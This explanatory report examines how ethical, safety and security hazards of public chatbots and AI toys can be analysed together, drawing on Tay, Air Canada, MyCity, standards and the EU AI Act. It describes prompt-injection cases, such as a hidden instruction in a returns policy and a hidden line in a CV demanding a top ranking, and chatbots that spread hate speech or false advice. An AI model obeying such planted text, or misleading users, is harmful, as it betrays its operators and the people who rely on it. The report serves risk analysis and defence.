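# Analysing the ethics, safety and security of public-facing AI systems together

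## What ethical hazards, safety hazards and security vulnerabilities are

A public-facing AI system is one that members of the public use directly, so its operator cannot choose or vet its users. Examples include customer-service chatbots, talking toys and the assistants on government websites. Such a system can harm people when it works as its designers intended, when it fails, or when somebody attacks it. Ethicists, safety engineers and security specialists mostly study these harms separately. A combined analysis covers all three kinds of harm and how one kind can cause another.

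### Tay

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to the account's biography, Tay would become smarter as more people talked to it. Users sent it racist and sexist abuse, which it repeated back to them, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016). Tay also denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known female game developer, as Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*. eWeek reported more than 96,000 tweets on the account, which is roughly a hundred a minute.

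Microsoft explained the event as a security problem. In a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, class Tay as a case of poisoning. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI, applies that term to adversaries who modify a model's underlying data or the labels on that data. The term fits Tay only loosely, because ordinary conversation was the data and nobody had to break into a dataset. Many of the worst tweets also seem to have come from a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay post whatever sentence a user typed. It never became public whether Microsoft built that function in or Tay picked it up from its users.

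That day on Twitter, Tay published hate speech, including the claim that the Holocaust was invented, to people who had never agreed to take part in what Microsoft called a "machine learning project". It made little difference to those readers who had supplied the words. This ethical reading would hold even if there had been no coordinated group and Tay had picked up its abuse from sincere users.

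A safety engineer would look at what it took to stop the bot. Microsoft had foreseen some trouble, since Tay gave canned answers on certain sensitive topics. But no limit on content or speed stopped the posting, so staff spent hours deleting the worst tweets and then took the account offline. A week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing. The bot fell into a loop and posted the same sentence several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Nobody had attacked it this time, but people again had to shut it down. Tay injured nobody physically, so calling the missing limit a safety hazard stretches the term a little. The same gap in a toy with motors or a chatbot that advises on medicine doses would clearly be a safety hazard.

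### Harm, hazard, risk, threat and vulnerability

Harm is damage to people, their rights or well-being, property, society or the environment. This definition is broad, but no broader than those used in professional practice. *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* (2018) examines the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, in which harm includes physical and mental injury, unjustified disclosure of information and damage to reputation. Under the code, people can cause harm even when they are doing their assigned work with good intentions.

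A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) follows the machinery safety standard ISO 12100, in which a hazard becomes a hazardous situation when a person is exposed to it, and the hazardous situation may then lead to harm. A hot surface in an empty room is a hazard but not yet a hazardous situation. With chatbots, this exposure step is easy to overlook. A wrong answer about a medicine harms nobody until someone who takes that medicine reads it, so who reads the answer matters as much as how often it is wrong.

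Risk is a hazard or threat weighed by the severity of its harm and its likelihood. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) illustrates the difference with a language model whose output favours some groups over others. The biased output is the hazard, and Khlaaf states the risk by adding a severity ("critical", because the output could incite violence or cause consequential errors for many people) and a likelihood ("occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten).

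A threat is a possible hostile act against the system, or the person who might carry it out, and a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can deliberately exploit. In Tay's case, the trolls were the threat, and the vulnerability was that any stranger could make the bot say what they chose. Because a threat can lead to a hazard or count as one, as Khlaaf notes, security findings belong in the same list as ethical and safety hazards.

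People disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Tuovinen and Halunen give the example of a user who gets around ChatGPT's safeguards and has it write something unethical. One could call this a vulnerability, or argue that a general-purpose tool is inherently open to misuse and that the safeguards are arbitrary limits on what it does. They also found a public database of AI vulnerabilities with an entry for ChatGPT failing to follow a user's restrictions on wording, which looks like an ordinary defect. They conclude that whether anyone can exploit a failure depends on where the system is used. The same lapse in wording might matter a good deal if another program acts on the output.

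### Ethical hazards in BS 8611

The most widely used definitions of ethical hazard come from British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Winfield and Winkle (2020) quote the 2016 edition in *RoboTed*, a study of an imaginary robot teddy bear. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", and an ethical hazard is "a potential source of ethical harm". An ethical risk is the probability of ethical harm, judged from the frequency and severity of people's exposure to the hazard. This differs from the engineering definition of risk because it includes the severity of the exposure but not the severity of the resulting harm, so an analyst who wants to compare ethical risks with other risks has to assess the severity of the harm as well.

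The British Standards Institution (BSI) withdrew the 2016 edition of *Robots and robotic devices* on 27 March 2023, according to its catalogue entry (BSI, 2016). The current edition is BS 8611:2023. BSI (2023), describing the revision, says that ethical hazards are broader than physical ones because they also include psychological and social hazards, and that every physical hazard implies an ethical one. The revision changed the standard's main table and two of its clauses. Formal assessments should use the definitions in the 2023 text, since the wording above comes from the withdrawn edition.

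A second reason for care is that the foreword of the 2016 edition leaves out "non-embodied autonomous systems", according to the trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017). A chatbot on a website has no body, so applying these definitions to one extends them beyond their intended purpose. The extension seems reasonable, because a system without a body can still deceive people or cause a loss of privacy. But BS 8611 is guidance, and nobody can claim to comply with it, even for a robot.

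Many ethical hazards need no malfunction, which sets them apart in practice. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, considered a home robot that watches a person's face and offers to set up a video call with a relative when the person looks lonely. Even if the robot does this perfectly, the person may forget that it is watching, or begin to trust its guesses about their mood over their own feelings. The paper's list of hazards came from a workshop whose five participants were its own authors, so it shows what people can imagine and does not measure what happens in homes. Menon and colleagues also point out that believing a system is biased can itself hurt someone, whether or not the bias is real. By contrast, a person who wrongly believes that a stove is on does not get burned, although the fright may count as an ethical harm.

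The categories overlap, most visibly on the environment, which appears in definitions of both ethical harm and safety. An analyst can record such a hazard once under both labels, since the labels are there to keep analysts from overlooking hazards.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people and its surroundings. In much AI research, it means that a model's goals and behaviour follow human intentions or values, which researchers also call alignment. Khlaaf objects to the second usage because engineers would call a statement of what people want a system to do a requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. In her example, a self-driving car is required to move into the right lane for its turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake,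 accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit.

Khlaaf argues that harm still arises from well-meant specifications, because complex systems meet conditions that their designers never considered. This answers a possible defence of the AI usage, that a fully aligned system would be safe in both senses because human intentions surely include not hurting anybody. For example, a home robot might remind its owner to take a tablet at eight o'clock when the owner has already taken one at half past seven. The owner then takes a double dose, even though the robot did precisely what everyone wanted.

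In this report, "safety" has its engineering meaning, and "alignment" refers to the other meaning. A safety hazard is a condition in which the system can injure people or damage property or the environment, with or without a fault. Khlaaf distinguishes safety work, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security work, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. Tay needed both, because users influenced the bot and its posts then affected readers.

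### What changes when the system faces the public

The deployer of a public-facing system, meaning the organisation that puts it before the public, cannot train the people who use it and keep everyone else behind a fence, as a factory can with a robot. BS 8611 covers part of this problem. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* notes the standard's warning that some users cannot read the instruction book or understand an alarm. Some users are children. Winfield and Winkle's teddy bear has a mode in which parents can listen and speak through the toy, and they rate as high the risk that a child cannot tell when this mode is on. The child may then confide in the toy without knowing that a parent is listening.

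Attackers are hard to keep out because they look like customers. They use the same text box at the same hours, and their first few messages may be ordinary. Deployers tend to think of security as protecting their own assets, but an attack can hurt users without costing the company anything. Tuovinen and Halunen find that ethics guidelines treat security as a duty to the people the system affects.

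Repetition also matters. If a harmful answer turns up once in ten thousand conversations, a tester who tries five hundred will probably not see it, but a service that holds a hundred thousand conversations a day will produce about ten daily.

The deployer also may not control the model. A shop or a city council commonly rents one from a developer, knowing little about its training data and perhaps having no say over when the developer changes it. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models lack any stated conditions of use, which leaves too many possible applications for anyone to assess their risk. The deployer does know the application, but it often lacks knowledge of the model.

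### How a chatbot is put together

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return a pair of shoes. The chatbot uses a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text that produces, piece by piece, a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. On its own the model has no access to the shop's current rules, so the surrounding software assembles one long text containing the operator's instructions (be polite, discuss only this shop's goods), the conversation so far, and any documents that a search step has retrieved, in this case the returns policy. The model's continuation of this text becomes the reply.

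Filters check the customer's message, the chatbot's reply, or both. Tools let the chatbot take actions such as looking up an order or paying a refund, which the software carries out when the model's output contains a request in an agreed format. Logs record the inputs and outputs. Investigators need these records after an accident, but they also accumulate personal data.

In most chatbots of this kind, the model does not change during a conversation, so users cannot retrain it by talking to it, as Tay's design allowed. They can instead use prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions in place of its operator's. This works because the operator's instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved documents all reach the model as text, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish instructions from material to read.

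The attacker can type that text directly or leave it somewhere for the chatbot to find. In a small demonstration from BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, the demonstrator hid an instruction in a shop's returns policy, then asked the assistant an innocent question that made it fetch the file. The assistant carried out the hidden instruction instead of its original task. One trial on one set-up can't show how often such attacks succeed, but it does show that the person asking the question need not be the attacker. Outside the laboratory, Tuovinen and Halunen list a Twitter bot, remoteli.io, that users hijacked through prompt injection, and they mention incidents in which the technique let an outsider run code on the host computer. The damage depends largely on the tools the chatbot can use. An attack on a chatbot that can only talk may embarrass its owner, but if the chatbot can pay refunds,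 the owner may lose money.

### Paths between the three

Some problems of one kind lead to harm of another. The best-known example is a security attack that could cause injury. In 2018, researchers altered road signs so slightly that people could still read them, but an image classifier of the sort a self-driving car might use could not. The paths in the table get less attention, and the evidence for them is uneven. Tuovinen and Halunen describe the poisoning of a decision system as a possibility but give no recorded case. Nightshade, in the second row, is a real tool that its makers present as a defence for artists against companies that ignore requests not to use their work. The last row combines the listening function of Winfield and Winkle's imaginary toy bear with the risk of hackers reaching its sensors, which they list separately.

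| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| An attack causes unfairness | An attacker poisons the training data of a system that makes decisions about people, and its decisions become biased against one group (Tuovinen and Halunen). |
| An ethical failing invites attack | A developer trains an image model on artists' work without their consent, and artists use Nightshade to poison the images it collects (Tuovinen and Halunen). |
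| A safety feature exposes data | A toy lets parents watch over a child through its camera and microphone, and a hacker who gets in can watch and listen too (after Winfield and Winkle). |

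## Why the three are usually analysed separately

A poisoning attack that makes a system's decisions unfair concerns both security specialists and ethicists, but the two groups often work in different departments and publish in different places. This separation is partly historical, but it also has a good technical reason, because methods designed for accidents can fail completely against an attacker.

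### Research communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about other topics, which left 6,442. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They classified each researcher in the same way, based on all of that person's papers combined.

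Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one camp. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that about half would have done so if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

It is less clear whom the 83.1% describes. Of these 4,564 authors, 51.0% were mixed, 27.0% were pure safety and 22.0% were pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted links to mixed authors, but two of their other percentages strongly suggest that they left them out. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with each other, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. If safety researchers had 100 links among themselves, they would have about 36 with ethics researchers, who would have about 77 among themselves. Of these 213 links, 177 are within a camp, which gives 83.1% without counting any links to mixed authors.

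So Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out the mixed authors, in which case the figure describes fewer than half of the authors, or to have assigned each of them to a camp, in which case many people in each camp have written about both subjects.

They also report that the connections between the camps depend on very few people. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of these connections. The figure in the results table is for authors, the best-connected 5% of whom lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the camps. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a few prolific authors and has little to do with the divide.

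The distance between the camps also needs careful interpretation. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% that random labels would give. However, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were linked this closely, against 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. Ethics research may be more a collection of small, separate groups than a rival camp.

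The labels depend on which words a paper uses. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers about explaining a model's decisions could be labelled differently because of a single word. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, and its decisions matched those of human annotators more than 90% of the time, but the labels are still based on keyword counts.

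For public-facing systems, the study's main limitation is its definition of "safety". Its safety terms include "power-seeking", "existential risk" and "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down), so they cover mostly alignment. They also include "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking", so some security research counts as safety, but the instructions to the language model excluded papers about traditional cybersecurity threats. The one conference devoted to secure machine learning supplied 112 papers, less than 2% of the total, and the sample contains no general security conference. Engineers who analyse hazards in railways or medical devices rarely publish at any of these venues. The study therefore gives good evidence of a gap between ethics and alignment research, but very little evidence about how far either is from security or safety engineering.

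Roytburg and Miller trace the gap partly to a disagreement over priorities. Some ethicists argue that work on remote catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. The ethicists' complaint has little bearing on a talking toy, whose hazards are all present ones, but the engineers' complaint matters because a tester checking whether the toy treats children fairly needs to know what would count as unfair. Habit probably also keeps the two groups apart. Roytburg and Miller observe that conferences still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, even the conference they were writing for, whose purpose is to bring the two together.

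### Safety engineers and security specialists

Khlaaf's two aims, protecting the surroundings (safety) and protecting the system (security), lead to different questions in practice. When reviewing a pharmacy's chatbot, a security specialist usually works from confidentiality, integrity and availability, and asks whether a stranger could read other customers' orders, change the chatbot's instructions or knock it offline. A safety engineer asks how the chatbot could harm the people who rely on it, such as by telling a patient the wrong dose. Even a faultless security review could miss that error, because nobody has attacked the system.

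In March 2023, Khlaaf complained that AI researchers borrow techniques from both professions without the knowledge needed to make them work. For example, some had proposed using DREAD, a scheme for scoring security threats, to rate harms to the public. Khlaaf objected that such scores are subjective and meant for ranking vulnerabilities. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but in work on language models, "red teaming" now usually means probing a model for harmful outputs. A deployer who reads that a developer has "red-teamed" its model could easily conclude that somebody has tested the defences of the whole service.

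*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same division to explain a dispute about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Critics of jailbreak research point out that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are naive and impractical, so the attack creates little danger. From a security point of view, a safeguard that strangers can switch off has failed, whatever the model writes. Both arguments are sound, because the critics are estimating present harm, while the security researchers are testing a safeguard that may have to prevent worse harm when the model is more capable or has access to more tools.

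The best technical reason for keeping separate methods is that accidents are easier to predict than attacks. As Qi and colleagues explain, accidental failures are fairly stable once identified, so an engineer with enough data can estimate how often they happen. Attackers, however, change their methods and look for the weakest point. Suppose an odd sequence of words makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's address, and a customer types it by accident once in a million conversations. A safety engineer might reasonably give this failure a low priority, but anyone who discovers the sequence can use it repeatedly and tell others about it. Security specialists therefore tend to plan for the worst case and pay less attention to past frequencies.

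The same safeguard can work well for safety and badly for security. According to Qi and colleagues, training a model to align with human values and filtering its inputs and outputs reduces accidental harm. Attackers still get around these measures easily. The measures do protect ordinary users, which people sometimes overlook when they cite successful attacks as proof that the measures are worthless.

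Ethical hazards fit on the safety side of Khlaaf's division because they also involve harm from the system to people. Qi and colleagues put bias, toxic content and misleading information there. The difficulty is that an engineer who has spent a career preventing collisions may have no training in recognising humiliation or unfair treatment, and she will not know to look for them from a list of physical injuries.

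### Ethics guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents on ethical principles for AI and grouped their contents under 11 headings. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. They treated safety and security as signs of non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm, which they found in 60 documents, rather than giving either its own heading. A company's promise to keep its servers secure and a warning about robots injuring people would therefore count towards the same total, so the total doesn't show how many documents discuss attacks.

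*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), another comparison of guidelines, has the same problem. It uses a single table row for "safety, cybersecurity", with marks for 15 documents.

Tuovinen and Halunen conclude that ethicists usually see security as something that makes other principles achievable. They base this on the review by Jobin and colleagues and a closer look at some well-known guidelines. The individual documents vary a good deal. The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles state that systems should be "safe and secure" without defining either word. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation distinguishes a safe system, which does no unwanted harm, from a secure one, which has no weak points an attacker could use. The guidelines of the European Commission's expert group add that systems should not be open to malicious use.

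It is reasonable to treat security as a means, because few people value a strong password for its own sake and poor security can undermine almost any ethical principle. But Tuovinen and Halunen describe cases in which somebody defeats a security measure for a defensible reason. For example, a person can put specially designed stickers on a hat to confuse a facial-recognition camera in a public street. The operator sees this as an attack, but the wearer may be refusing surveillance she never consented to. An analyst who assumes that better security always serves ethics would consider only the operator's view.

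The guidelines also have a gap on psychological and emotional harm, which matters for chatbots and toys. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents mention it less often than discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Their 2019 review predates the mass use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, so newer guidelines may give more space to users who become attached to a machine or distressed by it.

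### Funding programmes, standards and government institutes

Safety and security were treated separately long before chatbots became a concern. Qi and colleagues recount that, in the nuclear industry, governments negotiated separate treaties for preventing accidents and for protecting against malicious people. Laws and arrangements for sharing information then also developed separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since suggested that the two communities would benefit from working more closely together.

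American funding for AI research has followed the same pattern. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded work on defending AI against deception. Research on how an attack on a system leads to an injury might not have fitted neatly into either programme.

Standards can also send people to different sources for safety and security. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the two as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. For safety, NIST directs readers to practice in fields such as transport and healthcare, and for security to its own Cybersecurity Framework. These are sensible sources, but each has its own vocabulary and experts.

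The British government separated security from ethics when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. These risks include the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse.

There is a case for this choice, since a single institute cannot study everything and Britain has other regulators for discrimination and personal data. But those regulators do not specialise in attacking AI models, as the institute does. If a model treats users unfairly only after somebody has manipulated it, the institute's staff are best able to discover this, yet they have been told that bias is not their focus. The announcement does not describe their daily work, and they may well come across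 unfair treatment while looking for something else.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the work across several articles and between providers, which develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use it. The three duties in the table apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
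|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The provider | Keep the system accurate, and make it withstand errors and attacks such as data poisoning |
| 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Some deployers | Before first use, work out whom the system will affect, how it could harm them and what to do if it does |

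The EU AI Act's requirements on ethics, safety and security overlap. Article 9 covers both injuries and violations of rights, and requires providers to consider misuse that they can reasonably foresee. A provider could therefore include attacks in its risk management and satisfy Article 15 as part of the same work. The articles don't require separate teams, but a company that assigns one article to its lawyers and another to its security department will end up with separate teams anyway.

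Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, so it leaves out many deployers. For example, a private employer might use a chatbot to interview and rank job applicants. The chatbot is high-risk, so its provider has duties under Articles 9 and 15, but the employer does not have to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

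One applicant then hides a line of text in his CV, telling the model to rank him first. The provider's security team would probably recognise this as a prompt injection, and could block the hidden text and close the matter in a day. It might not occur to anyone to look for applicants who had already lost an interview because of it. The most serious harm in the case may have been the unfair treatment of those applicants, whom nobody had attacked directly.

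Most ordinary public chatbots fall outside all three duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in which a stand-alone system can count as high-risk. A shop's returns assistant is not in any of these fields. A council chatbot that tells residents when to put their bins out is not high-risk either, but one that evaluates whether a resident qualifies for a benefit would be. Under a separate rule for products, an AI toy is high-risk if the AI is the toy itself or a safety component of it, and if toy-safety law also requires an outside body to assess the toy.

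The operators of other chatbots still have obligations. The Act bans certain practices, including manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and data-protection and consumer law continue to apply. The Act also contains a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). But it does not require a shop to look for hazards in its chatbot, separately or together.

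An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). It postponed most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, the chapter that contains Articles 9, 15 and 27. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For systems built into products such as toys, they begin on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

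SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) stresses that the Act still generally applies from 2 August 2026 and that the Omnibus postpones only certain duties. AKOS lists a new date for only one transparency duty, the machine-readable marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine should therefore already apply. However, Articles 9, 15 and 27 do not bind any public chatbot in the EU before December 2027, so organisations that carry out the assessments earlier do so voluntarily.

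### Whether to merge the analyses

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) argues for a clear boundary between the two fields, using an example from telecommunications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To detect accidental changes, she adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text. If noise alters the message, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match, and Bob will know there is an error. But an attacker who rewrites the message can calculate a new checksum. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Someone who knew only about noise would choose the checksum and leave the message open to attack.

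Lin and colleagues distinguish safety, which deals with unintentional harm, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. They expect this boundary to help researchers choose methods, funders direct their money and regulators write suitable rules. This is a persuasive argument for having both kinds of specialist, but intent is a poor way to sort cases because an analyst often doesn't know what somebody intended. Qi and colleagues mention Tay as an example of casual users giving a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, which is deliberate behaviour but hardly the work of professional attackers.

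The boundary also has no natural place for harm that a company causes deliberately, or at least knowingly. For example, a toy might encourage a child to keep talking because longer conversations sell more subscriptions. The toy is working as its maker intended, and no outsider has interfered with it. Lin and colleagues put bias and "ethical oversights" under safety, as unintended behaviour. That description fits a model that picked up a prejudice from its training data, but not a product designed to keep a child talking for profit. Their classification also reverses the one that Jobin and colleagues used, since the ethics guidelines place security and safety under ethics, while Lin and colleagues place ethics under safety. In both cases, specialists in one field might reasonably assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

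Despite their title, Lin and colleagues want the fields to work together. They would keep separate definitions and methods, but they call for a unified risk management framework, with ethicists, lawyers and social scientists on the same teams as safety engineers and security experts.

Khlaaf would go further and put threat modelling, the structured search for ways to attack a system, inside a safety assessment, because she thinks a threat can count as a hazard. In the recruitment case, the assessment would begin with applicants losing a fair chance and then look for possible causes, including hidden text in a CV as well as a biased model or a software fault. Khlaaf's operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to behave properly, also includes characteristics such as age, disability and race, so assessors are more likely to consider ethical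 hazards than if they worked from a list of physical injuries.

A safety assessment that includes threat modelling can still miss attacks that have not yet hurt anyone outside the company. If somebody steals a copy of the model, or switches off a safeguard and gets a harmless answer, the assessment may have no injured person to start from. Khlaaf recommends safety frameworks where safety and harm are the main concerns, and she does not claim that they replace security work in general. Her risk ratings also depend on likelihood, which is hard to estimate for attacks because it can rise sharply as soon as someone publishes a working method. She leaves the estimation of likelihood to future research.

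Qi and colleagues propose that organisations manage safety and security together while stating the aims of each explicitly. They worry that people who rely on a single word will misunderstand each other. For example, academics might campaign for "AI safety" regulation and assume that it includes protection against attackers. Policymakers who use the narrower meaning could then write a law that leaves attackers out, and both groups would believe they had agreed. Naming both aims prevents this with little effort. Cisco, the network equipment company, has since published a joint taxonomy of safety and security threats.

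All three papers argue from examples, and none compares how many hazards teams would find in the same system under the different arrangements. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explicitly address the communities that work on fairness and privacy, although they advise risk managers to draw on them. A team that followed their proposal exactly would probably catch the hidden text in the CV, and it would check whether the chatbot still worked properly afterwards, but it would need someone else to ask what the employer owed to the applicants who had already been rejected.

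## Setting the scope and listing what can go wrong

Analysts begin a combined analysis by setting its scope: what the system is for, who will use it, whom else it can affect and which parts of it the deployer controls. They then list ethical hazards, safety hazards and vulnerabilities together, and judge severity and likelihood later. Mistakes in these first steps are hard to correct, because nobody will rate, reduce or test for a hazard that is missing from the list.

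### Air Canada and MyCity

Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's discount for bereaved travellers, and the customer paid too much for flights. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, recount that the airline pointed to the correct information elsewhere on its website in its defence. The tribunal replied that customers could not be expected to know which parts of a website were more accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay more than $600 in damages.

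New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023, under a plan to help businesses. A city official cited the Air Canada case as the kind of incident that would be unacceptable in a government service, but MyCity gave answers that contradicted the city's policies. It reportedly told users that landlords could refuse Section 8 vouchers, which help poorer tenants pay their rent, and that businesses could refuse cash. Both statements were false. The city added a disclaimer to the website and described the launch as a period of testing. The chatbot was still online in April 2024.

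### What belongs in the scope

The purpose should be narrow enough for someone to decide whether a given question falls within it. "Helping businesses" is too broad because landlords run businesses, so it could include a landlord's question about vouchers, which is about housing law. A narrow purpose also helps accuracy. Stanley and Lettie point out that a chatbot's search step becomes less likely to find all the most relevant documents as the collection grows.

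The description of users should include people who try to manipulate the system, children and people in distress, because any public chatbot will attract them. For example, a Chevrolet dealer offered a chatbot to its customers, and one user manipulated it into agreeing to sell a new car for $1 and calling this a legally binding offer.

People who never use the system are the easiest to forget. A landlord who acted on MyCity's answers could unknowingly break the law by turning away a tenant, who could lose a home without ever having seen the chatbot. Khlaaf also includes the workers who label training data. One of her sample hazards is the distress of a labeller who has to read material promoting hate crimes against people who share their gender identity. A city that rents a model does not employ these workers, but it can ask the supplier about their working conditions.

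The scope should state who can change the instructions, the documents, the web page and the rented model, and whether they must give notice. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD had to disable the AI component of its customer-service chatbot after a system update, because the chatbot had started to swear and criticise the company. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's errors, and a deployer should expect to be held responsible for errors in the parts it rents.

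### The operational design domain

Khlaaf proposes writing the scope as an operational design domain, an idea she takes from automated driving. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in bad weather, and its maker should say so. Her version for AI has five categories, which the table applies to an imaginary chatbot for city services.

| Category | What it records | Entry for the city chatbot |
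|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and the task | Opening hours, refuse collection and permits for small businesses; no advice on housing disputes, benefits, health or emergencies |
| Users and agents | Everyone with a part in the system, including the people whose data it uses | Residents, business owners and visitors, some of them children or in distress; tenants and employees affected by answers that other people receive; two members of staff who read flagged conversations each weekday |
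| Vector | The points where data or an attacker can enter and where outputs can cause harm | The text box, the city's web pages, the rented model, the software that connects them and the stored conversations |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language and race | Residents who write in Spanish or Chinese, people who use screen readers, and migrants who are afraid to give their names |
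| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect | Residents' messages, policy documents, staff time and the budget for the model |

Khlaaf encourages organisations to add their own categories. A public chatbot needs one for questions outside its domain. If a tenant writes that the landlord has changed the locks, the city's chatbot would give the number of the housing office. If someone reports a gas leak, it would give the emergency number. Staff would write both replies in advance.

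The entry about staff needs to be precise, because the phrase "human review" would hide what they cannot do. Companies often say they have a "human in the loop", but Khlaaf lists nine roles that such a person might have, from correcting errors to being a "warm body" who is merely present. If the city's two members of staff read conversations the next morning, they can correct a web page or telephone a resident, but they cannot stop a wrong answer from reaching anyone.

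Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model's risk without a stated domain, partly because of the number of cases to consider. Her sample lists of 17 applications and 19 protected characteristics make 323 combinations, before counting different users or points of attack. Specifying one application reduces these to 19. She also compares AI with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

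The harm also depends on the application. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, shut down its chatbot Tessa after it gave weight-loss advice to people seeking help for eating disorders. Similar advice from a gym's chatbot might have been unremarkable. A tester who did not know who would read the answer could easily have approved it.

General tests are useful, and Khlaaf's claim would be too strong if it meant otherwise. A model that obeys instructions hidden in documents will probably do so in both a shop and a city hall, so its developer can measure this once for everybody. But each deployer has to work out what an obeyed instruction could do in its own service. Her position paper illustrates the method with three sample hazards and reports no trial on a working service.

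### When the public ignores the intended use

One objection to operational design domains is that the public does not read them. A tenant who finds her locks changed at midnight will type her question into whatever system is available, whether or not the city intended it for housing disputes. The deployer could then use the document as an excuse and tell her that her question was outside the intended use.

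This is a good objection to a domain defined only by a website notice. Stanley and Lettie note that controlled studies have not supported the supposed effects of disclaimers and suggest that cautious wording in the answer itself may work better. Despite New York's disclaimer, residents still had to work out which answers to believe, as Air Canada's customer did.

The domain is more useful as a tool for analysis, because analysts can look for ways a system might leave it, which Khlaaf gives as one of the domain's purposes. Each likely departure goes on the list of hazards. The city has written down that housing disputes are outside the domain, so somebody has to ask what happens when a tenant raises one anyway, and a tester can check whether the prepared reply appears.

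A car can often detect rain or identify the type of road, but a chatbot has to infer from a few words whether a question is within its domain. "Can I change the locks on my shop?" may be about security or about evicting a business tenant. Some out-of-scope questions will get past any such check, so the city should also consider the effects of a wrong answer.

### One format for all hazards

The list needs a format that works for both a biased answer and a stolen password. Khlaaf's template gives each hazard's source, description, triggering event and potential effects, and has a field for each category of the domain. In her example of a program that classifies skin cancer, the hazard is that the training data did not represent some groups properly, the trigger is the program's use on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer.

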